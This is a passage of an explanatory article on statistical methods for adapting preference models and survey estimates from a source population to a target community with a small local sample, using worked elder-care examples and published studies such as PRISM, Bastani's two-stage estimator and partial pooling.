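# Adapting preference models from one population to another community with little local data

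## What it means to move a preference model to another community

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of several options a person or group will prefer, or how a group's answers to a question will divide among the available choices. Developers of chat assistants fit such models to people's choices between replies and use them to steer the assistant toward replies that people like. Social scientists fit them to surveys to estimate what a population thinks. The predictions depend on the people who supplied the data, called the source population. Someone may then want predictions for a different group, called the target community, such as another country, a religious minority or a migrant neighbourhood. The original model may be wrong for that community, and collecting a new dataset as large as the original usually costs too much. The modeller can often afford a local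 sample of a few dozen or a few hundred answers from the target community. Adaptation means making the original model work for the target community using only that local sample.

### What goes in and what comes out

Much preference data consists of comparisons. A person reads a question and two possible answers, A and B, and picks one. The model takes in the same question and answers, computes a number for each answer (its reward), and turns the gap between the rewards into a probability:

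P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and no finite gap gives certainty. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both rewards changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself and isn't usefully comparable with a reward of 3 from a separately fitted model. To fit the model, a developer adjusts its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

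The formula also applies when there is no separate reward model. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. This method uses the same logistic curve but replaces the reward with the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write a given reply than it was before training, multiplied by a constant.

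Surveys produce another kind of data, in which each respondent picks one of several fixed answers and the quantity of interest is the share of the group that picks each one. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) computes a country's share for an answer by dividing the number of respondents who chose it by the number who answered the question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) does the same for groups within the United States and, where the pollster supplies weights, uses them to correct for people the sample over- or under-represents. A preference model for survey data takes a question, its answer options and some information about the group, and outputs a set of shares that sum to one.

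The two forms are closely related. If each survey answer has a reward, exponentiating the rewards and dividing each result by their total gives a set of shares. With only two answers, this calculation reduces to Bradley-Terry. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) use this relationship in *Group Preference Optimization*. They treat each survey answer like a chatbot's reply, use the group's share for that answer as its preference score, and normalise the model's predicted scores within each question.

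A predicted share means little unless the population is specified. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the goal as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), where x is the question, y an answer, g the group, and M and H stand for model and humans. It is easy to leave out g, but doing so can hide large errors. In their hypothetical example, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the model swaps the two probabilities. Its prediction for the whole population is 0.5, which is correct, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

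### An example: caring for an elderly parent

Suppose people write to an advice service about an elderly parent who can no longer manage alone. A preference model scores each piece of advice from 0 to 1 on three features: how far it respects the parent's autonomy, how far it fulfils family duty, and how much it costs to follow. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The cost weight is negative because people like advice less as it gets more expensive.

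Option A is to help the mother stay in her own flat, as she wishes, which serves only autonomy. Option B is to move her in with her daughter, which serves only family duty. Neither option costs anything.

| | Source population | Target community |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (autonomy, family duty, cost) | (1.0, 0.4, −0.3) | (0.5, 1.2, −0.3) |
| Reward of A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reward of B | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gap, A minus B | 0.6 | −0.7 |
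| Probability of choosing A | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The correction that turns the source parameters into the ones that fit the target community is (−0.5, +0.8, 0). The zero means that both communities give cost the same weight. If two pieces of advice differ only in cost, with one free and the other at the top of the scale, both communities choose the free one with probability 0.57. A modeller who tested the source model only on such pairs would find nothing wrong with it.

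The 0.33 could mean that a third of the community firmly favours A and the rest firmly favour B, or that every member wavers and picks A one time in three. One answer per person is not enough to tell these cases apart, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.33 for both.

### New cases or new judgments

Suppose the advice service opens in a new town and the model's predictions get worse. One possible explanation is that the letters are different. For example, half the letters in the old town might be about money, compared with nine in ten in the new town. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the mix of cases differs but people in both towns would judge any given case the same way. The standard remedy is to refit the model with the old judgments reweighted so that each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs locally. Here, judgments about money would get a weight of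 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and all others a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. This requires many local letters but no local judgments. If the new letters raise an issue that the source population never considered, someone has to judge those cases, but people in the old town could do it as long as the towns differ only in their cases.

The other explanation is a preference shift, a change in how people judge the same case. Letters are no help with this. The two towns could send in word-for-word identical ones and still choose A with probabilities 0.65 and 0.33. The information exists only in the answers of local people, which is why a preference shift, unlike a covariate shift, calls for a local sample of judgments. (The reasons why communities differ in this way are a matter for theories of value pluralism, which hold that there are several basic values and that they can conflict.)

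Real data mix differences in the cases people bring with differences in the replies they prefer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let people from many countries open conversations with chat models on topics they chose. The cases differed between groups. Older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people from every other region raised abortion less often than Americans. The researchers then looked for near-identical prompts from different people. One cluster, about whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Even when the prompts were nearly the same, people still differed in which replies they preferred. Kirk and colleagues also explain that a difference in cases can easily be mistaken for a difference in preference. In their example, if men ask more about aliens, and a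 particular model is poor on aliens, men will appear to dislike that model.

Translation mostly changes the cases a preference model judges and leaves its preferences largely the same. Durmus and colleagues put survey questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish to a chat model trained mainly on English text, with human feedback mostly from North Americans. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of respondents in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

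### The main datasets

A researcher can detect a preference shift only if people from different communities have judged the same thing. Surveys provide this because everyone gets the same questionnaire.

The World Values Survey is the broadest, with over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* merges Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022 and contributes 66 countries and territories, with the European Values Study. National teams draw probability samples of adults, with a target of 1,200 effective respondents in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million people and at least 1,500 in very large or diverse ones. Most interviews are face to face. Each team must translate the questionnaire into every language that 15% or more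 of the country speaks, so speakers of smaller languages may not have a version in their own. The sample includes only private households, so a question about elder care would miss parents who already live in a care home. Because each sample is drawn from a whole country, a community that makes up 2% of the population supplies about 24 of 1,200 respondents. Fieldwork for Wave 8 began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page.

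Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for work on language models, from 2,203 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey, together with each country's answer shares. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% of American respondents chose the economy, compared with 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. Pollsters asked most of the questions in only a few countries, as *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) notes, so anyone comparing a fixed set of countries has to drop the questions that were not asked in all of them. National shares also hide disagreement within each country, as Durmus and colleagues acknowledge.

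OpinionQA covers a single country in more depth. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, and it contains 1,498 questions with answer distributions for 60 demographic groups. Pew recruits the panel of about 10,000 people from a random sample of postal addresses and lends tablets to some households without internet. The sampling is good, but everyone is in the United States, the dataset is in English, and panelists have sometimes given the answer that looks respectable. The groups are overlapping categories such as "65 or older" or "Democrat", whose members may share little else.

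PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Participants scored each reply from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They matched samples of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, with some remaining skew, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. All participants speak English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 65% of participants are white and more than 40% come from the two census-matched countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt normally has one judge. This makes it hard to tell whether scores differ because people judge differently or because they were judging different conversations.

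The Community Alignment dataset is larger and partly fixes that last defect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 2,582 prompts have at least ten annotators each. The annotators came through a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

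The dataset's main novelty is the set of replies people choose from. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies at random from a standard model, in 60 to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values, or none expressed values centred on economic and physical security. Someone who would have liked a religious answer to a message about bereavement then cannot choose one, and the data do not record that preference. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write several replies at once that represented different values.

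Agarwal and colleagues object that both PRISM and Community Alignment mainly capture preferences among generic assistant replies and do not isolate the values behind them. Kirk and colleagues' findings lend this some support, since length, formatting and refusals all affected scores, but together those features accounted for only 6% of the variation.

### What the modeller can do

A modeller who has a source model and expects to get a local sample can use the source model unchanged, fit a new model to the local data alone, or combine the source model with the local data.

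Using the source model unchanged takes no extra money or time, and it is the best choice where the communities agree, as they do about cost in the elder-care example. But its errors persist where they disagree. In a community where two thirds prefer option B, it will keep predicting 0.65 for option A however many people it serves. Averages across a whole population can hide the harm to one group. Kirk and colleagues simulated having panels of 100 people choose one chat model for everybody. Compared with a representative panel, a panel of white participants appeared to choose better for the population at large but worse for non-white participants.

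A model fitted only to local data avoids this built-in error, but its estimates are noisy. Suppose 20 people in the target community choose between A and B, and the true share for A is 0.33. The estimate will typically miss by about 0.10, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.54, which is too wide to establish which option the community prefers. With 100 people, the interval narrows to about 0.24 to 0.42.

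Even so, the source model is so far off on this pair that an estimate from three local answers has a smaller expected squared error than its 0.65. If A against B were the only question, the modeller could ignore the source model and just collect local answers. But a working model has to handle thousands of questions, and a hundred local answers would leave most of them with none.

Combining source and local data lets the modeller keep what the source data established about cost and use the scarce local answers to estimate the weights on autonomy and family duty, where the communities differ. In practice nobody knows in advance which weights those are, and the methods for combining the data vary mainly in how they determine this. If the source model pulls the estimates in the wrong direction, the combined model may predict worse than a model fitted to the local sample alone, which is called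 negative transfer. A fair test therefore compares the combined model with both the source model alone and a model trained only on local data. Zhao and colleagues compare theirs with the unadapted language model and with models they train separately on each group's own answers.

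## Fitting a small correction to an existing model

When only one number is at stake, such as the share of a community that prefers option A, simple arithmetic shows whether the source model or the local sample is the better guide. Suppose the source model's figure is off by d. Its squared error is d², however many local people the modeller interviews. The average of n local answers has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. The local average therefore has the smaller expected error once

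n > σ²/d²

This threshold is the break-even sample size. For yes-or-no answers, σ² is largest, at 0.25, when the community splits evenly. If the source model is off by 0.2, the threshold is then 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, so seven answers are enough. It rises to 25 answers for an error of 0.1, 100 for an error of 0.05 and 625 for an error of 0.02.

The modeller could also take a weighted average of the two figures. The best weight for the local average is d²/(d² + σ²/n), which is 0.53 with seven answers and d = 0.2. The expected squared error is then 0.019, compared with 0.036 for the local average and 0.040 for the source model. At best, this method halves the smaller of the two errors. Choosing the best weight also requires knowing d, which the modeller can only estimate from the same seven answers, with a standard error of about 0.19.

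### Why many weights change the picture

A preference model has many weights, and estimating each one takes local data. Suppose the advice service from the elder-care example scores 100 features instead of three, and the two communities give the 97 added features the same weights. The correction is still −0.5 for autonomy, +0.8 for family duty and zero for every other feature. If the modeller uses the source model unchanged, the squared errors of its weights add up to 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89.

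Under the simplifying assumptions that the features are uncorrelated and that n local observations estimate each weight with variance 1/n, a model fitted only to local data has a total expected squared error of p/n, where p is the number of weights. With three weights, the local model would become more accurate than the source model at four observations. With 100 weights, it would need 113, because every weight on which the communities agree adds 1/n to the local model's error and nothing to the source model's.

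With 200 local observations, the local model's error is 100/200, or 0.50. A modeller who knew which two weights differed could estimate only those two and keep the other 98 from the source model, reducing the error to 2/200, or 0.01. A suitable method can achieve much of this reduction even when the modeller doesn't know which weights differ.

### The two-stage estimator

Bastani (2018) gave a two-stage method of this kind in *Predicting with Proxies*. It addresses the general problem of having plenty of data on a related task but little on the task that matters.

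In the first stage, the modeller fits the source weights w_S to the source data in the usual way. In the second, the modeller holds w_S fixed and uses the local sample to find the correction δ that minimises

(average loss on the local sample with weights w_S + δ) + λ × (size of δ)

For comparison data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The modeller computes the source model's reward gap for each local comparison and fits a logistic regression with that gap as a fixed offset, so the regression only corrects the source model's errors.

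The number λ controls how heavily the second stage penalizes departures from the source model. If λ is zero, the second stage amounts to fitting a new model to local data alone, while a very large λ makes δ zero and leaves the source model unchanged. To choose λ in her experiments, Bastani set aside 30% of the local sample, fitted the correction on the rest with many values of λ, and kept the value whose corrected model best predicted the answers set aside.

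The second stage needs only w_S from the first, so a polling organisation that is not allowed to release its respondents' answers can still publish its fitted weights, and someone else can do the local correction. *Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression* (Li, Cai and Li, 2020) uses a variant that loses this advantage because it pools the source and local data in the first stage. This gives a compromise set of weights, which the second stage corrects with the local data.

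### Sparse and dense corrections

The modeller also has to decide how to measure the size of δ, and this choice has a large effect. The ridge penalty adds up the squares of the entries of δ, and the lasso penalty adds up their absolute values.

Suppose that estimates from 200 local observations alone differ from the source weights by (−0.57, +0.73, +0.07) for autonomy, family duty and cost. The true correction is (−0.5, +0.8, 0), so each estimate is off by 0.07, a typical error at this sample size. With uncorrelated features, the ridge penalty multiplies every difference by the same factor. The best factor for the 100-feature model is 0.64, which makes the correction (−0.36, +0.47, +0.04). This changes every weight, including the cost weight, which should have stayed the same.

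The lasso penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every difference and sets any difference smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.12, the correction becomes (−0.45, +0.61, 0), and the cost weight stays at its source value. With either penalty, the estimates of the real changes are too small. The true probability that someone in the target community chooses option A is 0.33. The source model predicts 0.65, the ridge-corrected model 0.44, and the lasso-corrected model 0.39.

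The table gives the total expected squared error with 100 weights and 200 local observations, with each penalty set at its best level. In the sparse case, only the weights for autonomy and family duty differ. The lasso does better here mostly because ridge adds some noise to the other 98 weights, which should not change. In the dense case, the same total difference is spread evenly, so every weight is off by 0.094.

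| | Sparse correction | Dense correction |
|---|---|---|
| Source model unchanged | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Local data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ridge correction | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Lasso correction | 0.05 | 0.44 |

Ridge gives the same error in both columns because, with uncorrelated features, it averages the source weights with the local ones. Like averaging two estimates of a single number, this can at best halve the smaller error. Bastani proves more generally that averaging the two fitted models, or fitting one model to both datasets with extra weight on the local observations, improves on the better of the two models by at most a constant factor. A lasso correction can beat this limit, but only if the true correction is sparse.

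Whether the correction is sparse depends partly on how the modeller describes the options. If "family duty" is one of the features, a community that cares more about it differs from the source population in one weight. If the features are thousands of numbers taken from inside a language model, the same difference may be spread over hundreds of weights.

### How fast the error falls

The total squared error of a model fitted only to local data is proportional to p/n. For a lasso correction with s nonzero entries, it is proportional to s log(p)/n if the source data are plentiful. With p = 100, s = 3 and n = 200, p/n is 0.50 and s log(p)/n is about 0.07. The local-only model would need about 1,450 observations to bring p/n down to that level.

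The logarithm comes from not knowing which weights differ. Among 100 estimates that are pure noise, the largest is typically between two and three standard errors from zero, and with p estimates it grows roughly as the square root of 2 log(p). The lasso has to subtract an amount on that scale to remove the noise, so it shrinks each real correction by about as much. Squaring that shrinkage and summing over the s real corrections gives s log(p)/n, up to a constant.

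The two rates are equal when s log(p) = p, which for 100 weights means about 22 nonzero corrections. Since the rates leave out constants, 22 is only a rough guide to where the advantage ends.

The constants are also larger for choices between two options than for numerical ratings. A single choice carries little information, so the variance of each estimated weight is at least 4/n, instead of 1/n, if the features have the same spread as before. In the 100-feature example, a model fitted to 200 local comparisons alone would have an error of at least 2.0, more than twice the source model's 0.89. It would need about 450 comparisons to match the source model. Bastani shows that the two-stage method keeps its rate for logistic models, again with a larger constant.

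Bastani's bounds add up absolute rather than squared errors, so the error bound is p/√n for local data alone and s/√n for the two-stage method, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two-stage bound also includes a term for noise in the source weights, s·p/√N, where N is the number of source observations. By this bound, N must be p² times n before the source noise stops mattering, which is two million source observations for 100 weights and 200 local observations. The bound is evidently conservative, since in her simulation with 100 features, 1,000 source observations and 150 local ones, the two-stage method came very close to a model given the true correction.

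Li and colleagues instead limit h, the sum of the absolute values of the correction's entries, and allow any number of entries to be nonzero. In the elder-care example, h is 1.3. When source data are plentiful, the squared error is at most proportional to h√(log(p)/n), which is about 0.20 with p = 100 weights and n = 200 observations. This bound is weaker than the 0.05 for exactly two nonzero entries, but it still holds if the other 98 weights also differ by tiny amounts. Li and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better rate across all the cases their assumptions cover. One assumption, which Bastani does not require, is that only some of the features matter to the target community.

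### What has to be true

These results assume that the same features and formula describe both communities, with only the weights differing. If people in the target community judge by something the features don't capture, this kind of correction cannot account for it. The results also assume that the source data are rich enough to determine every weight and that the noise does not produce extreme outliers.

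The local observations must also be independent. Two hundred comparisons from 20 people are not independent, because each person's answers resemble one another, so the effective sample size is smaller than 200.

The local comparisons must vary in a way that lets the modeller estimate the change in each weight separately. Suppose every comparison is between option A, which serves only autonomy, and option B, which serves only family duty. From the answers, the modeller can tell that the gap between the two weights has shifted by 1.3, but not how much each weight has changed. A correction of −0.5 to autonomy and +0.8 to family duty fits these data as well as a correction of 0 and +1.3, and both incur the same lasso penalty. But the two corrections give different predictions for advice that affects autonomy alone, and the modeller can only find out which is right by asking about such advice.

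Differences in the mix of cases also do some harm. Li and colleagues prove their best rates for the basic method when the features have the same distribution in both populations. In *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Tian and Feng (2021) extend the approach to logistic and other models and find that their guarantee weakens when the distributions differ too much.

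### Are real corrections sparse?

Bastani's two applications suggest that related models sometimes differ in only a few coefficients. In data from the travel site Expedia, she compared a model of which hotels people click on with a model of which hotels they book. With more than two million observations, she could fit both accurately, and nearly all of the 15 coefficients agreed. The main exception was price, which deterred people from booking much more than from clicking. When she kept only 10,000 observations, the two-stage method closed half the gap between the best simpler method and the model fitted to all the data. It identified price as a difference in about 70% of the trials. But the two models describe different actions by the same travellers, so the result is little evidence about differences between communities.

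Her other application does carry a model from one population to another. The source data covered 980 patients of two large healthcare providers, the local sample covered 301 patients of a smaller one, and about 100 features were used to predict diabetes. The two-stage method predicted best by a clear margin. The correction often included a recorded diagnosis of obesity, which 5.6% of the source patients and 0.9% of the local patients had. Their measured weights relative to height did not differ significantly; the difference was in how staff filled in the records. A correction fitted to preference data could likewise reflect how a community uses a rating scale rather than what it values, and one could not tell which from the predictions alone.

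Bastani also simulated a dense correction, and the two-stage method did only slightly better than fitting one model to both datasets with extra weight on the local data. Wrongly assuming that the correction is sparse need not be disastrous, because λ can fall to zero if that predicts the validation answers best.

### Negative transfer and the choice of sources

A wrong guess about whether the correction is sparse or dense can still make the adapted model less accurate than one fitted to local data alone, which is called negative transfer. Suppose a modeller takes the lasso setting that worked best in the sparse case, subtracting 0.12 from every difference, and uses it in the community with the dense correction. The total error is 0.71, compared with 0.89 for the unadapted source model and 0.50 for local data alone.

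Tian and Feng show how this happens with real communities. They predicted which party won each American county in the 2020 presidential election, treating one state at a time as the target and the other 48 in their data as sources. They used 1,081 predictors built from county-level figures such as population and racial composition. The eight target states had at least 75 counties each. The table gives the percentage of held-out counties each method got wrong in four of these states, averaged over 500 random splits.

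| Target state | Lasso on the state alone | One lasso on all states | Two-stage, all states | Two-stage, selected states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 7.5 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Virginia | 9.5 | 21.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Michigan | 11.5 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| North Carolina | 15.6 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 9.3 |

Fitting one model to all the states helped in Michigan and North Carolina but nearly tripled the errors in Mississippi. Across the eight states, it helped in four and hurt in four. Adding the second stage brought the error below that of the state-only lasso in all eight, though by very little in Mississippi. Boosted decision trees fitted to Mississippi's own counties got only 5.3% wrong, better than any version of the two-stage method there. A modeller checking for negative transfer should therefore compare against the best local model available, not just a local version of the same method.

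The last column uses a test to decide which sources to include. The modeller splits the local sample into three parts. For each source, the modeller fits a model to that source and two of the parts, measures its loss on the third, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The modeller then repeats the procedure without any source, to get a local model for comparison. A source passes if its model's average loss exceeds the local model's by no more than a set multiple of the variation between the three parts. *Transfer learning for high-dimensional Factor-augmented sparse linear model* (2025) uses a version of the same test.

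In the election data, selecting states with the test worked only slightly better than using every state. The test helped more in simulations with ten sources. When only a few of the ten resembled the target, the two-stage method with all ten did worse than local data alone, so the second stage doesn't by itself prevent negative transfer. With the test, the method did almost as well as it would have if the right sources had been known in advance.

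Those simulations had 200 local observations. With 60, each part contains only 20, and the verdict on a source could easily turn on a few people. The test also judges each source before the second stage has corrected it, so it may reject a source whose one large error would have been easy to fix. Li and colleagues avoid a firm yes or no. Their method, Trans-Lasso, builds several estimates from different sets of sources and combines them according to how well they fit held-out local data. They prove that the result is never much worse than a lasso fitted to local data alone, however misleading the sources are. (Someone with surveys from many communities can also estimate how much communities typically differ and set the strength of the correction accordingly, which is what hierarchical models do.)

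### Correcting a community's average opinion

Sometimes the modeller needs only the average answer to a particular question. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), corrects that average without changing the model. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) traces the method's logic to older survey methods that combine a random sample with a model's predictions.

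Suppose a town wants to know what share of its residents support a new care home. A model predicts each resident's answer from census details such as age and household type, and the predictions average 62%. The town then asks 200 residents chosen at random. For each one, the modeller subtracts the prediction from the actual answer to get a residual. If the residuals average −9 points, the model's predictions are about 9 points too high on average, and the corrected estimate is 53%.

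Even a badly biased model does not bias the result, because the residuals measure the bias and the correction removes it. This works only if the 200 people are a random sample of the town. If mostly supporters agree to answer, the corrected figure will be too high.

The precision depends on how much the residuals vary. If their standard deviation is 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√200, or 3.2 percentage points. The average prediction adds almost no error when the town is large. Without the model, the standard deviation of the answers is about 0.50 and the standard error is 3.5 points. Using the model therefore improves precision as much as surveying roughly 246 people instead of 200. Either way, the 95% interval around 53% includes 50%, so it is still unclear whether a majority is in favour.

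Even this gain requires predictions that distinguish between residents. Knowing a country's overall answer shares doesn't help, because a model that predicts 62% for everybody leaves residuals that vary exactly as much as the answers do, and the corrected estimate is then just the local average. To reduce the residual standard deviation to 0.45, the predictions must correlate with individual residents' answers at 0.43 or more.

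If the predictions are poor, subtracting them adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1:

estimate = average of (weight × prediction) over everyone + average of (answer − weight × prediction) over those asked

A weight of 0 gives the plain local average, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The modeller chooses the weight that minimizes the estimated variance.

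Unlike a correction to the weights, this method needs local answers to every question it is used for. For example, two hundred answers about a care home correct only the estimate for that care home. But the method doesn't require the correction to be sparse or the model to have any particular form.

### Language models as survey respondents

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used this method to correct surveys in which a language model answers in place of people. They tested it on an American survey of what people eat and on two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, using either prompts that described each respondent or models fine-tuned on survey data. Before correction, the average error of the estimates ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value, depending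 on how they generated the answers. After correction with 100 human answers and a tuned weight, it was between 3% and 5%.

Most of that improvement probably comes from the 100 people. The tuned weights on the language model's predictions averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the human answers. The gain in precision over human answers alone is a better measure of the model's contribution. At best, this gain was equivalent to having 14% more respondents, and for most combinations of survey and method it was below 6%. With the weight fixed at 1, using the language model reduced precision by as much as discarding 32% to 43% of the human sample on average.

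Ye and Yoganarasimhan found similarly small gains on two larger sets of questions. One pairs more than 2,000 people's answers to behavioural economics questions with GPT-4o's predictions for the same people. The other is a large American election survey from 2024, for which they generated predictions with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same number of respondents for every question, the tuned method reduced squared error by 3.6% on the first set and 1.5% on the second. The best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first and 40 of 133 in the second. On divisive subjects such as Gaza, the language model often gave nearly the same answer for everyone, and predictions that barely vary cannot help.

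Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by changing how many people answered each question. For a fixed total number of respondents, the best plan gives each question a number proportional to the standard deviation of its residuals. A question with a standard deviation of 0.45 should get one and a half times as many people as a question with 0.30. The standard deviation is unknown before the survey, so they trained a model on past surveys to predict it from a question's wording. This raised the reduction in squared error to 11.4% and 10.5%, equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer respondents.

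All the language models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may predict individuals better, which would increase the gains. Both teams used surveys of Americans. Language models may well predict Americans better than members of a small community that has left little text online.

With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the least biased estimates by using 200 to fine-tune the language model and 800 for the correction. The same answers can't be used for both, because a model makes smaller errors on the answers it was trained on than on other people's.

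They also checked how a single correction for the whole population affected seven subgroups in the diet survey. The error fell for six of them, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

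## Partial pooling: estimating one community from surveys of many

A modeller with one source model and one local sample can estimate how far the target community differs from the source population only from the local answers. Surveys of many communities also show how far communities usually differ from one another. A hierarchical model estimates that typical difference and uses it to set the weight given to a small local sample. Statisticians call this partial pooling because each community's estimate comes partly from its own data and partly from the other communities' data.

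Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an elderly mother should stay in her own flat. Let θ_j be the true share of community j that would answer yes. The model treats these shares as draws from a common distribution with mean m and standard deviation t:

θ_j ~ Normal(m, t²)

The average of n local answers scatters around θ_j with variance σ²/n, where σ² is again the variance of a single answer. The best estimate is then

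w × (local average) + (1 − w) × m, with w = t²/(t² + σ²/n)

This is the earlier formula for averaging a source model's figure with a local one, with t² in place of the squared error d².

Suppose the other communities average 0.70 with t = 0.10, the local answers average 0.50, and σ² is 0.25. With 50 local answers, w is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.005), or 0.67, and the estimate is 0.57. With ten, w falls to 0.29 and the estimate is 0.64. The other communities carry the same weight as σ²/t², or 25, local answers. With no local answers, the estimate is 0.70.

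### Learning how much communities differ

The averages from past surveys vary more than the communities do, because each average contains sampling noise. The modeller finds t by subtracting the variance due to that noise. Suppose 40 communities each supplied 100 answers, and their averages have a variance of 0.012. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.20/100, or 0.002. The remaining 0.010 is t², so t is 0.10.

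With only five communities, t is much less certain. Values from 0.04 to 0.14 would all be quite compatible with the same data, and across that range the estimate from 50 local answers would fall from 0.65 to 0.54. A fully Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of t instead of picking one, which matters most for the stated uncertainty. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tried a version that plugs in a single estimate of t, and in one simulation its intervals contained the true value only 26% of the time.

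The same idea extends to a preference model with many weights if each weight has its own t. If 40 communities agree about cost and disagree about family duty, the fitted t is small for cost and large for family duty. A few local answers will then barely move the cost weight but can move the family duty weight a lot. This amounts to a ridge penalty whose strength differs from weight to weight, and it partly solves the problem of not knowing which weights to correct.

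### Why unusual communities lose out

Partial pooling reduces the average error across all communities, but it can increase the error for an individual community. Suppose the true share in the target community is 0.40, three standard deviations below the mean across communities. With 50 local answers, the estimate will average 0.50, ten percentage points too high. With ten answers, it will average 0.61.

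For a community at distance d from the mean, partial pooling has a smaller expected squared error than the local average only if

d² < 2t² + σ²/n

With 50 answers and t = 0.10, the limit is about 16 points. If the distribution is normal, roughly one community in nine lies beyond that and would do better with its own 50 answers alone. The proportion may well be higher in practice. People tend to commission a local adaptation because they already suspect that a community is different, so the target is usually not a random draw from the communities surveyed before.

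One remedy is to pull each community towards a prediction based on its characteristics, instead of towards the overall mean. Suppose the share saying yes falls steadily as the proportion of three-generation households rises. The target community has many such households, and a regression across the surveyed communities predicts 0.52 for it, with a remaining spread of 0.05 around the regression's predictions. Fifty local answers averaging 0.50 now give an estimate of 0.51, and ten with the same average give 0.52. But the smaller spread also makes the prediction count for as much as 100 local answers, so if the relationship doesn't hold in this community, correcting the estimate will take many local answers.

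Another remedy is a heavy-tailed distribution, which allows for the occasional community far from the rest, so the pull weakens as the local average gets more extreme. If 50 answers average 0.20, a normal distribution with t = 0.10 gives an estimate of 0.37. A Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation puts the most probable value at about 0.25.

Communities may also fall into clusters. Suppose three quarters of them lie around 0.75 and the rest around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each cluster. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 0.70 and 0.10. If fifty local answers average 0.50, the community has about a 95% chance of belonging to the lower cluster, and the estimate becomes 0.54 instead of 0.57. With only ten answers averaging 0.50, it is about equally likely to belong to either cluster, and the estimate is 0.64, the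 same as without clusters. A better description of the other communities can't help much until there are enough local answers to tell which of them the new one resembles.

### What pooling gained in a Korean survey

Kim's main experiment used data from 8,675 people in a South Korean household panel to estimate what share of each of 14 age-and-sex groups used services such as YouTube and messaging apps. Kim repeatedly drew small samples, fitted several estimators to each, and compared the results with the full survey. Partial pooling was as accurate with 100 respondents as separate group averages were with about 384. Even with 800 respondents, its average error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the separate averages.

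Kim then left out one group at a time and had the model estimate it with no local answers. Here the predictors mattered most. A model that pulled groups towards the overall mean had an average error of 14.2 points with 50 respondents from the other groups and 12.6 with 800. With the same increase in respondents, the error of a model that used age and sex as predictors fell from 11.1 points to 4.6. More data about other communities help to estimate an unsurveyed one only if the model can relate those communities to it.

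The stated uncertainty was less reliable. With all groups sampled, the 95% intervals from partial pooling contained the true value 86% of the time at 50 respondents and 82% at 800. The extra data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the errors caused by the model's assumptions. The groups were age groups within one country, and the questions were about media use, so the gain could be quite different for moral or political opinions across communities. Buttice and Highton, whom Kim cites, found across 89 issues that the method's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample.

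### Correcting for who lives there

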